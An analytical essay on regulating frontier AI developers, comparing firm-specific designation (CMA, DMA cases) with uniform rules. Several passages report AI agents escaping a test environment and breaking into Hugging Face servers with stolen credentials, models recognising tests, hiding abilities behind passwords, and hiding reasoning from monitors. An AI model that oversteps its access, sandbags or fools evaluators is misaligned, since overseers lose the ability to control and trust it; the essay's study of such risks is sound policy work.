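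Suppose the current target is for Ashgrove's safeguards to last 20 hours against testers, and Ashgrove could make them last 60 at little extra cost. If Ashgrove expects the regulator to raise the target to whatever it achieves, it may stop at 25. The regulator then gets weaker safeguards and learns less about what is possible, which makes it harder to know what to ask of other developers.

A regulator can weaken the ratchet by promising not to change a target for several years, as regulators do with price caps. But supporters of firm-specific duties value them partly because officials can revise them quickly, and if officials can revise Ashgrove's duties at any time, Ashgrove has a reason to hide good news. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer 1985) suggests instead basing each firm's target on the performance of the others, so that Ashgrove's results would affect its rivals' targets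 more than its own. This works best with many similar firms, but there are perhaps six frontier developers, and they are quite different from one another.

### What finding out is worth

In an invented example, a safeguard would bring the public a benefit worth £10 million. It would cost a developer either £2 million or £12 million, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. The regulator wants the largest benefit after costs.

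| What the regulator does | Result if the cost is 2 | Result if the cost is 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempts any developer that pleads high cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imposes the safeguard on everyone | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Learns the true cost and exempts only high-cost developers | 8 | 0 | 4 |

If officials believe every plea, every developer will plead and none will install the safeguard. Tailoring duties this way is worse than imposing a uniform duty. Tailoring with full knowledge is better than a uniform duty by an average of 1 per developer, so it is worth doing only if getting that knowledge costs less than that.

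Audits can reduce that cost. A low-cost developer saves 2 by lying. If a liar that gets caught has to install the safeguard and pay a fine of 8, it loses 10, so lying is unprofitable once the regulator audits slightly more than one plea in five. Only the high-cost developers, who make up half of the total, would then plead, so the regulator would audit about a tenth of all developers. The regulator would still gain from auditing even if each audit cost almost 10. But this assumes that audits are always accurate. If they exposed only half the liars, the regulator would need twice as many.

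Giving developers a choice could cost the regulator even less. If they could pay a fee of 5 instead of installing the safeguard, those with a cost of 2 would install it and those with a cost of 12 would pay the fee. The regulator would get the right result without investigating anyone. But the fee works only if skipping the safeguard does the same harm at every developer. The developer with the most dangerous model may also be the one that would lose the most from a delay, so it would pay the fee and skip the safeguard.

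### When the harm is severe and uncertain

If the safeguard's benefit rises from 10 to 20, even a high-cost developer should install it. The regulator then gains nothing by learning each developer's cost and should require the safeguard of everyone. A large enough harm therefore removes one of the main reasons for tailoring rules to each firm.

The regulator may also not know which models are dangerous. Suppose the safeguard is worth 100 on one model in ten and nothing on the rest, and dangerous models are no more likely than others to be costly to safeguard. The average benefit is still 10 and the average cost is 7, so a uniform duty is still worth 3 per model. A regulator that could recognise the dangerous models would require the safeguard only for those, which would be worth an average of 9.3 across all models (a tenth of 93). Knowing which models are dangerous is worth up to 6.3, compared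 with 1 for knowing about costs. An AI regulator should spend most of its effort on testing models and much less on arguing with companies about costs.

Real tests miss some dangerous models, though. With these numbers, if a test never raises a false alarm, it has to catch about a third of the dangerous models for exempting those that pass to be better than a uniform duty. If the harm is ten times larger, so that the safeguard is worth 1,000 on a dangerous model, the test has to catch about 94% of them. The worse the possible harm, the more reliable a test must be before a regulator uses it to exempt anyone.

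The calculation also depends on what share of models are dangerous, which nobody knows. If it were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, a safeguard worth 1,000 on a dangerous model would bring an average benefit of 1 at an average cost of 7, and the uniform duty would do more harm than good. A sensible compromise is to require cheap safeguards of every developer and use firm-specific duties to add expensive ones where tests find a problem. Dangerous models that the tests miss would then still have basic protections.

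### How existing regimes get information

Telecoms regulators rely heavily on accounting separation. A dominant operator's network business sells lines both to rivals and to its own retail arm, and it could overcharge rivals by counting retail costs as network costs. With separate accounts, the operator must record what its retail arm pays the network business, as though they were different companies. In 2012 Ofcom used BT's accounts, with adjustments, to find that BT had overcharged other providers by almost £95 million for wholesale Ethernet lines.

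These accounts still require judgement, for example about how to divide the cost of a duct that several services share. They work because Ofcom sets rules for preparing them and can compare one year with the next. A safety regulator could ask for similar accounts of computing power, with separate totals for training, safety tests, internal use and customers. It might then notice if a developer was running thousands of agents on its own research.

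The CMA can make a designated firm perform a test as well as provide existing records. A safety regulator with that power could tell Ashgrove to run a specified set of attacks on an unreleased model and hand over the raw results. Ashgrove's staff would run the attacks, so officials would need to watch or rerun a sample themselves.

Under the DMA, gatekeepers write most of the account of their own compliance in the reports they submit. Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports* (2026) compared three years of these reports.

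| | Pages in 2024 | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 | Provisions with changes in 2025 | Provisions with changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 211 | 211 | 225 | 3 | 7 |
| Amazon | 32 | 178 | 178 | 0 | 1 |
| Apple | 12 | 240 | 299 | 2 | 6 |
| ByteDance | 52 | 56 | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 57 | 76 | 79 | 0 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 421 | 433 | 434 | 3 | 7 |

The six companies' reports were about 50% longer in 2025 than in 2024, but the companies changed their compliance measures for very few provisions. Wolters Kluwer describes 2025 as a year of waiting to see how the Commission would enforce the law. Changes became more common in 2026, and some followed complaints from outsiders. Until 2025, Alphabet said in three sentences that Android already complied with the rule on rival app stores because users could install apps from elsewhere. Rivals objected that doing so took too many steps.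 In its 2026 report, Alphabet said it was reducing the number of screens and creating a programme for registered app stores.

A company can also leave information out of its compliance report. Google's report omits its charges on developers who send users to offers outside its app store, a practice known as steering. In July the Commission found that Google had broken the DMA's rules on steering and on favouring its own services, according to *European Commission is right to prevent Google's anti-steering and self-preferencing practices* (2026) by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups.

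BEUC's *Cosmetic compliance* (November 2026) summarises evidence that the federation gave the Commission between June 2025 and June 2026. It argues that most gatekeepers often design screens to discourage people from choosing alternatives. It also accuses several of stalling on the duties that matter most to their business, including Meta on consent to use personal data, Apple on interoperability and Amazon on price controls. BEUC is a campaigning organisation alleging likely breaches, and the Commission has not ruled on all of them.

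The gatekeepers give a different account in their own reports. Agence Europe's *Meta and Apple criticise European Commission's approach* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Meta accused the Commission of making demands beyond what the DMA requires. In 2026 Apple described its talks with the Commission about its fees as constructive. Both statements came before BEUC's November report, so they don't address its specific evidence. BEUC's earlier *First bloom* credits the DMA with real benefits, including a choice of default browser on iPhones and contactless payments without Apple Pay.

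A regulator can settle some of these disputes by measuring what users do. *1,000 Days Past the DMA Deadline* (2026), by Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for browser competition, reports that no browser company has managed to move its existing EU iPhone users from Apple's browser engine to its own. Apple could describe its new rules for rival engines accurately and at length without mentioning that. When the Commission specified how Apple must make iPhones work with other companies' devices, it also required Apple to publish performance figures, which appear at the end of Apple's 2026 report.

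Besides these reports, the European Commission draws on meetings with gatekeepers, information from third parties, its own monitoring and public workshops, according to its 2026 review of the DMA. Even so, the European Parliament (2026) warned that gatekeepers' information advantage could undermine supervision. Rivals who responded to a Commission consultation also complained of delaying tactics and a lack of transparency, according to Agence Europe's *Direct competitors of digital giants criticise European Commission's poor implementation of DMA* (2026). An AI regulator would have fewer rivals and users of the regulated firms to help it.

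### Knowing without acting

Bank supervisors have the kind of access many people want AI regulators to have, but they failed to prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, examined why in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed the risk of rising interest rates, but they did not issue a finding until November 2022, four months before the bank failed. The bank also exceeded its own limits on this risk. In 2022 it responded by changing its model's assumptions, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk.

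The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and Barr found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable it had become. But they were also slow to act on problems they had identified. In August 2022 they began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, to make the bank fix its weaknesses, and they still hadn't delivered it when customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. Staff told the review that a policy change had led them to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion and to burden banks less.

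The Silicon Valley Bank case weakens the argument that an AI regulator mainly needs more access. Supervisors might record every year that Ashgrove was containing its test models poorly, yet never make it improve. A deadline for each finding would help. If Ashgrove hadn't fixed its containment within, say, 60 days, it would have to stop the tests unless a named official gave written reasons for letting them continue.

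### What is hard to see inside a frontier developer

Frontier developers use their most powerful models internally before the public can, and sometimes never release them. This internal use can be dangerous. In July 2026, after escaping from their test environment, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Customers can't report such failures because they have no contact with the model. California's SB 53 requires only summaries of the risks from internal use.

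Even a developer may not know everything its model can do. People often discover later that a model can do much more with better instructions, extra tools or a little further training, and researchers call the search for such abilities elicitation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* that most of the techniques they studied improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A regulator that tests a model may therefore underestimate what criminals will be able to do with it months later.

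Security is difficult to observe. Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a year without a known theft is poor evidence of good security. Companies may also keep break-ins quiet. In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had taken details from an internal OpenAI discussion forum the year before, and that OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. An inspector can check locks, logs and staff permissions, and can hire people to attempt a break-in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), describes 38 ways to attempt to steal weights.

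### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators get only the access that companies choose to give them. The least useful form is black-box access, in which the evaluator types requests and reads the model's answers. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators also need to examine a model's internal workings, train it further, and read documents about how the company built it.

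METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has had more than black-box access in some cases. *Details about METR's Evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) says that METR could read the model's reasoning and that OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. OpenAI had the right to review and approve what METR published. Such a right can protect genuine secrets, but readers can't tell what an evaluator would have written without it.

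A model's written reasoning is one of the better sources of evidence, because a model sometimes writes down that it intends to cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers could lose this source through changes in training. For example, penalising a model for undesirable reasoning may teach it to stop writing that reasoning down.

OpenAI brought METR in again after the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. An outside investigation of an internal incident improves on testing a finished product. But OpenAI chose to invite METR, and other companies are not required to do the same. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by 31 December may see more, depending on what their contracts allow.

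### How reliable the tests are

Tests are most trustworthy when they find a problem. An evaluator who gets a model to give working instructions for a weapon has shown that the model can do so. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. It could also measure improvement in safeguards. Finding a general way past those against biological misuse took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

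A regulator learns much less from tests that find no dangerous behaviour than from tests that find some. If testers try 300 times and never see a certain dangerous behaviour, the model could still show it in up to about 1% of cases (at the usual 95% confidence level). A service that handles a million similar requests a day could then produce up to about 10,000 dangerous answers a day. The 1% limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

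Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked several models to tell test transcripts from ordinary ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may well do better. This ability makes good behaviour during tests weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards, even though a model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it.

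In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the user typed a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough. An evaluator can use this method only if the company allows further training, so restricting access makes the test less reliable.

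Evaluators' numerical scores are imprecise too. METR rates a model by the length of software task it can complete half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 its estimate for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a plausible range of about 1 to 4.5 hours. If Ashgrove had to add safeguards once a model reached 2 hours, it could hire lawyers to argue that the true value was near the lower end of such a range. Nguyen and colleagues add that test results often come without any statement of uncertainty.

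Today's tests are therefore good enough to justify extra duties for a developer whose model fails, but rarely good enough to exempt one whose model passes. No developer or evaluator has shown that its tests catch close to 94% of dangerous models, and checking such a figure would require a large collection of models already known to be dangerous.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outsiders depend on a company's staff, as well as its documents, for information. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the paper on models' written reasoning. All three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership, and the company replied the next day (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

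OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further details of what they had done.

Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News reports that they also fear the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

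Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, especially when spies want them. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees at any developer now have a reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions, and the evaluator would find it hard to notice if they withheld information.

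A regulator with legal powers could reduce this problem by requiring a developer to let its staff answer questions from approved evaluators, and by banning retaliation against those who do. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to certain officials or managers, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients. The rule would need to include a secure way to pass on secrets, and the regulator would have to decide quickly when a company and an employee disagree about what the evaluator may see.

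## How long designation and enforcement take

After a regulator finds a danger, it still has to impose a binding duty on the company. The CMA's first case under its new regime, on Google's search services, took 20 months from the start of the investigation to a binding duty. The table separates the stages of the main cases because a firm can be designated long before it has to change anything.

| | Google search (UK) | Apple and Google mobile (UK) | Microsoft business software (UK) | First DMA gatekeepers (EU) | Amazon and Microsoft cloud (EU) |
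|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law passed | May 2024 | May 2024 | May 2024 | September 2022 | September 2022 |
| Case opened | 14 January 2025 | 23 January 2025 | 14 May 2026 | July 2023, when firms reported themselves | 18 November 2025 |
| Provisional view | 24 June 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 16 October 2026 | None needed | 25 June 2026 |
| Designated | 10 October 2025 | 22 October 2025 | Due by 13 February 2027 | 6 September 2023 | Pending |
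| First duty in force | 17 September 2026 | None by November 2026 | None | 7 March 2024 | None |
| First breach decision | None | None | None | 23 April 2025 | None |

### The UK cases

The nine-month limit on investigations has worked. The CMA designated Google three days before the deadline, according to its official case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*. But the law sets no deadline for the duties that follow. The CMA published a "roadmap" of possible measures and began consulting on actual duties on 28 January 2026, rather than alongside the designation.

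The CMA imposed the first duty on 3 June, requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features. The *Publisher CR Notice* gave Google six months to comply, and nine months for controls over individual pages. Two weeks later the CMA imposed two more duties. The duty to rank search results fairly takes effect on 17 December. The duty to let users transfer their search data to other companies took effect before the other two, after only three months. According to the *Data portability CR notice*, this was feasible because Google can comply by offering British users the tool it had already built for the DMA. An AI regulator could similarly save time by starting with tests that developers already run for someone else.

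A fourth duty, on users' choice of search engine, is still unfinished. In June 2025 the CMA (2025) listed it among the measures likely to bring the quickest benefits. The CMA published a revised proposal on 23 September 2026 and the responses on 26 October (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026).

The mobile cases have moved more slowly. The CMA planned to start consulting on duties for Apple and Google in autumn 2025, but in February 2026 it sought views on voluntary commitments by both companies about app review, app ranking and the use of developers' data. It published the final commitments on 1 April, just over five months after designation. The CMA says it will move to formal requirements if the companies break them, and much of that process would start only then.

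On 30 June it proposed duties that would let app developers steer users to pay elsewhere. On 20 October, almost a year after designation, it proposed another duty that would open the iPhone's contactless chip to rival payment apps.

Steering was not a new problem. The CMA had opened competition investigations into Apple's app store in March 2021 and Google's in June 2022. Linklaters' *Let's just wait and DMCC* describes a long "limbo" in which the CMA repeatedly extended the Google case before rejecting the company's commitments. The CMA closed both cases in August 2024, a few months before the new regime began. More than five years after the first investigation opened, app developers had only a draft duty to rely on. A legislature that spends years debating special powers over AI companies could cause the same kind of delay if officials put off using the powers they already have.

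The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced its Microsoft case on 31 March 2026 but didn't open it until 14 May, when the nine-month period for a decision began. The CMA published responses to its proposed designation on 2 December and has until 13 February 2027 to decide. If Microsoft's first duty then takes as long as Google's did, it will take effect in early 2028.

### The first gatekeepers and the 2025 fines

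The European Commission designates faster when a firm meets all the DMA's numerical thresholds. Companies that met them had to notify the Commission by 3 July 2023, and on 6 September it designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers. Their duties took effect six months later. The DMA already listed those duties, so the Commission did not have to draft or consult on them for each company.

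Enforcement took longer. On 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the duties took effect, the Commission opened investigations into Apple, Meta and Alphabet. On 23 April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for restricting app developers from directing users to offers outside the App Store, and Meta €200 million for making users either pay or consent to having their personal data combined. Both cases took slightly longer than the twelve-month target. The Alphabet investigations ended in July 2026, after about 28 months.

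Each of the 2025 fines was roughly 0.15% of the company's annual turnover, against a maximum of 10%. The decisions gave the companies 60 days to comply, and Apple announced new terms on the last day. Meta had already changed its advertising choices in November 2024, during the investigation, but the Commission wanted further changes. Meta agreed to offer another version from January 2026, 22 months after the duty took effect.

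### Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure

The Commission's cloud case shows how long designation takes when the thresholds don't determine the outcome. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened market investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure (SCL, *European Commission says Amazon and Microsoft cloud services may fall within the*, 2026). *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* (Stan, 2026) links the investigations to several major outages that had exposed the risk of relying on a few providers.

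AWS and Azure are the two largest cloud services in the EU, yet neither meets the DMA's thresholds. The user thresholds suit services that consumers use directly, such as search engines. A cloud provider can reach millions of people through the businesses that rent its computers but have far fewer customers of its own.

The Commission therefore had to show that each service met the three underlying requirements. On 25 June 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), it announced its provisional view that both did. EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026) gives its reasons:

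- **Significant impact:** both companies are already gatekeepers for other services. Their cloud businesses have high turnover and seem to have far outpaced competitors in capacity and investment.
- **Important gateway:** both have vast user bases, and customers find it expensive to switch. AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when businesses choose a cloud provider, and AWS and Azure seem to keep much of the new demand for AI within their own services.
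- **Entrenched position:** both have led the market for many years.

Amazon and Microsoft could then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. AWS argued that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that more rules could deter investment. Foo reports in *EU targets Amazon Microsoft cloud units Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Microsoft complained the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini. If Microsoft is right, that is a stronger reason to investigate Google than to exempt Azure.

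*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 2 October that the Commission had drafted a decision to designate both services, though the timing could slip. The twelve-month target passed on 18 November, and the Commission appears not to have made a final decision by 5 December, so the DMA's duties don't yet apply to either service. Even if the Commission designates them before the end of December, the companies will have until June 2027 to comply, 19 months after the case began.

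Judgement-based designation can be somewhat quicker. Apple's iPad operating system also fell below the thresholds, and the Commission designated it in April 2024 after less than eight months. But in all three cases the Commission was investigating companies it already knew well. A safety regulator would have no such knowledge of a small developer like Birchfield, so it would need something like Ofcom's power to make a temporary finding in an emergency and consult afterwards.

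By contrast, the CMA decided on 31 March 2026 not to prioritise SMS investigations into the same two cloud services for the time being, although its own inquiry group had recommended in July 2025 that it do so. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls the decision a surprise. AWS and Microsoft had announced changes to their cloud services in March. By October, the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) was reporting that the two companies could do more to improve customers' choice.

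### Delay in the courts

A legal challenge causes less delay if the duties apply while the court considers it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its DMA designation in November 2023. In February 2024, the EU's General Court refused to suspend the designation, so ByteDance had to comply on the same date as the other designated firms. The court dismissed the case in July. Apple and Meta have also appealed against their 2025 fines.

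Delays can be much longer, as they were in US telecoms. The Telecommunications Act of February 1996 required dominant local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals, a policy known as unbundling. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide which parts, and it issued its rules that August, within the six months Congress allowed. But an appeals court suspended the pricing rules in October.

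In *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court restored the FCC's authority over prices but rejected its list of network parts. The FCC wrote a second list in 1999, and an appeals court in Washington sent it back in 2002. The FCC wrote a third in 2003, and the same court struck down much of it in 2004. A fourth took effect in March 2005, and the court upheld it in *Covad Communications v. FCC* (2006), more than ten years after Congress passed the Act.

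Much of the dispute was about whether rivals would be "impaired" without access to a part of the network, which the Act told the FCC to consider. The courts repeatedly found that the FCC had read this too broadly. A law that let an AI regulator act against models that "materially increase" a risk could lead to a similar dispute. The policy still had some effect during the litigation, when rivals leased millions of lines. The FCC's rules covered dominant local companies as a class, so the case also shows that uniform rules can lead to long lawsuits.

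### What developers released in the meantime

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released many frontier models during the CMA's search case. The table lists some of them.

| Stage of the Google search case | Models released |
|---|---|
| Investigation: 14 January to 10 October 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), o3 (16 April), Claude Opus 4 (22 May), GPT-5 (7 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) |
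| Designation to the first duty imposed: 10 October 2025 to 3 June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December), Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February) |
| Time allowed for complying with that duty: 3 June to 3 December 2026 | GPT-5.6 (preview in June, full model in July), GPT-6 Astra (September) |

OpenAI released GPT-5 less than four months after o3. A nine-month investigation into the dangers of o3 would have ended after most users had moved to a more capable model.

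Designation can still be useful for AI because it applies to the company and remains in force when the model changes. A regulator that had designated OpenAI in early 2025 would still have had authority over GPT-6 Astra. But a designated company with no duties is free to release what it likes, and Google was in that position for eleven months. Basic uniform duties could cover a developer during that time.

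### Delays that come back with every duty

Designation is supposed to move the slowest work to the start, but in the Google search case it moved less than half of the total delay there.

| Step | Time in the Google search case | How often it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the firm qualifies | 9 months | Once per activity, and again at renewal after five years |
| Preparing the proposals after designation | 3.5 months | For each new duty or group of duties |
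| Consulting and deciding | 4 to 5 months | For each new duty or group of duties |
| Letting the firm prepare | 3 to 9 months | For each duty |
| Investigating a breach | Up to 6 months by law | For each suspected breach |

The three duties came into force between just under eight and just under eleven months after consultation began, except for the page-level controls, which take thirteen. Suppose Ashgrove, the invented large developer, is already designated, and inspectors discover in January that its test environments leak. At the CMA's pace, a new duty to fix them would take effect between September and December, if officials had the proposal ready on the day of the discovery.

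Regulators sometimes need a new investigation to cover another service from a company they have already designated. Microsoft has been a DMA gatekeeper since 2023, but the Commission needed a new investigation to add Azure. The CMA would also need a new one to regulate Google's cloud service. These repeat investigations are needed because designation is tied to a market or service. A safety law could avoid them by designating the whole developer, including its internal research.

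### Ways to move faster

Supporters of designation can argue that these were the first cases, and that a regulator can act quickly once designation is settled. There is some evidence for the second point. In September 2024 the Commission began to specify how Apple had to make iPhones work with other companies' devices, and it finished in exactly six months, the limit in the DMA. However, Apple's deadlines for individual features ran into 2026. The UK mobile cases are weaker evidence. A year after designating Apple and Google, the CMA was still consulting on its first duties for them. Macfarlanes' *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google*, which reviewed the CMA's plans in early 2026, described the agency as trying to get back on track.

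A broad duty can work faster than any procedure because it may already cover a company's next product. Google announced major changes to AI in its search engine in May 2026, and the CMA said the publisher duty it imposed in June would apply to them. That duty requires Google to update its controls as its AI features change. Similarly, a duty for Ashgrove to contain every model it tests, released or not, would cover models that don't exist yet. The drawback of a broad duty is more argument about what it means in each case.

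Interim orders could shorten the wait, but only once the firm has a duty to breach. Google had no search duty until 17 September 2026, so the CMA couldn't have used its new interim power in the search case before then. The Commission didn't use its own interim power in the cases that led to the 2025 fines.

Ordinary competition law can work faster. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, about a month after it began considering an interim order. A regulator can therefore act against a named company within weeks, provided its staff can assess the evidence in that time.

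Companies also change their behaviour before they have to. *The publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) reported in August that Google was already introducing some of the new controls, four months before the deadline. The CMA says the data duty gives legal force to a voluntary tool. AWS and Microsoft changed some of their cloud terms in Britain without being designated.

These early changes tend to be the ones that cost firms little, though. Google could offer data transfers in the UK at little extra cost because it had already built the system. Apple, which earns commission on payments inside apps, kept its steering rules largely in place until the Commission had fined it and the 60 days were up. A frontier developer might likewise publish more test results as soon as a regulator asked, but resist a three-month delay to its best model until its last appeal.

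### How long AI laws took

Designation also needs a law to authorise it, so a fair comparison with uniform AI rules starts when each law was proposed.

| Law | Proposed | First relevant duty in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | December 2020 | March 2024 | 39 months |
| UK 2024 Act (SMS regime) | April 2023 | September 2026 | 41 months |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |
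| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, so those rules took less time than the table suggests. California spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, which was vetoed, and its total is 23 months if counted from that bill's introduction.

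Even so, both US states went from a first bill to binding duties in roughly half the time the UK needed for its first search duty. This is partly because SB 53 requires companies to write their own frameworks, which is quicker than having officials write a duty, consult on it and defend it. The bill also draws on much of the thinking behind SB 1047.

Designation would probably be slower than a simple uniform law for a first set of safety duties. It does better on later duties, but how much better depends on the legislature. The CMA's eight to eleven months is short compared with the time it would take to pass another AI Act. California's legislature, however, meets every year and could pass an amendment in about the same time as the CMA, if it had the votes and the governor signed.

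## Changing the duties as the products change

One argument for firm-specific duties is that officials can update them more easily than legislators can amend a law. The difficulty of an update depends on what has changed. If a designated firm launches a product that its duties already cover, the regulator doesn't have to change them. If a duty no longer suits the firm's products, the regulator has to revise it. If a product doesn't fit the legal category at all, the regulator must either interpret the category more broadly or ask legislators for a new one.

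### New products under an existing designation

In May 2026 Google moved AI Mode, the conversational part of search, to a newer Gemini model and redesigned the search box. The duty on publishers' content in the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) applies to generative AI in search generally, so the CMA didn't need a new investigation to cover these changes. The fair ranking duty, as the CMA proposed it in January, also covers AI Mode and the AI-written summaries shown with search results, according to SCL's *CMA proposes package of measures to improve Google search services in UK*.

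The CMA's designation covers AI Mode but not Google's Gemini assistant, a separate chatbot, even though people can ask both the same questions. This distinction can make sense in competition policy, because Google may have much more market power in search than in chatbots. It would make little sense in a safety law, because instructions for making a pathogen are equally dangerous in either product.

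### The search-choice duty

The CMA's proposed duty on search choice shows how a regulator rewrites a rule. The duty concerns choice screens, which ask people to pick their default search service from a list. When the CMA first listed possible measures for Google in June 2025, it said these screens might include AI assistants.

It published a full draft in January 2026. The CMA's *User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026) found that only about 20% of the Android devices in use in the UK showed Google's voluntary choice screen in an average year, and that the screen listed no services based on generative AI. Under the draft, Google would have to show users a screen they couldn't skip, both at set-up and at least once a year afterwards. A service could appear on it only if it met four criteria:

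- it handles the full range of general searches by searching the web;
- it provides the experience people expect from the search box it would take over;
- a significant proportion of UK users consider it a general search service;
- its provider runs and markets it with general search as "a core and central part of the service".

The last criterion was a serious obstacle for assistants such as ChatGPT, which people also use to write essays and computer code.

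The CMA discussed the draft with 30 businesses and four other organisations in February (CMA, *Proposed User Choice CR Roundtable*, 2026). The consumer group Which? (2026) supported criteria that would let in a broad range of providers. OpenAI asked for more precision (*Proposal for conduct requirements*, 2026). It also argued that the criteria weren't forward-looking enough, because Google's own search engine already ran on AI models (Rijo, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, 2026). But four respondents, including Guardian Media Group, said that AI services didn't belong on the choice screen because the CMA had left Gemini out of Google's designation.

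On 23 September the CMA published a revised draft without the fourth criterion. Its main reasons were that Google had announced potentially significant changes to its search service since January and that more people were using AI assistants to search. The CMA (2026) named ChatGPT and Perplexity as examples.

Both reasons are sound, but neither was entirely new. The January draft had already said that generative AI was changing how people search and that the criteria should adapt. The CMA was partly correcting a criterion that worked against its own aim.

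The September draft changed other things too.

| | January draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | Largely excluded by the fourth criterion | Can qualify under the remaining criteria |
| Yearly reminder | A full screen that users can't skip | A small notification that users can dismiss |
| Android phones already in use | Covered | Left out, except Google's own Pixel phones |
| Trial of another service | About two weeks | At least one week |
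| Places on the screen | About 12, some by popularity and some at random | Up to 12: if more qualify, the five most popular and seven at random |
| Publishers' content | No condition | Listed services must attribute it fairly |

The CMA called the new proposals "strengthened". DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, told the CMA that they were weaker than the January version and would leave out about 30 million Android phones, according to *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out* (Rijo, 2026). DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in a stricter duty, but it is right that people can ignore a notification more easily than a screen they can't skip. Google had objected that repeated screens would tire users, but the CMA decided in January that one short prompt a year was not excessive.

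The CMA estimates that the choice screen would cost Google £5 million to £20 million over five years, according to *CMA would put AI assistants on a 12-slot Google choice screen* (Rijo, 2026). That is low compared with UK search advertising revenue, which was at least £10 billion in 2024 alone. But the benefits are uncertain. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that choice screens alone had failed to change market conditions in Europe.

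Google argues that AI assistants fall outside the activity for which the CMA designated it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026), and the question remains undecided. The 2024 Act may support the CMA's position, because the Act's "open choices" objective concerns users' ability to choose between Google's services and those of other companies, which seems wide enough to include an assistant people use for search.

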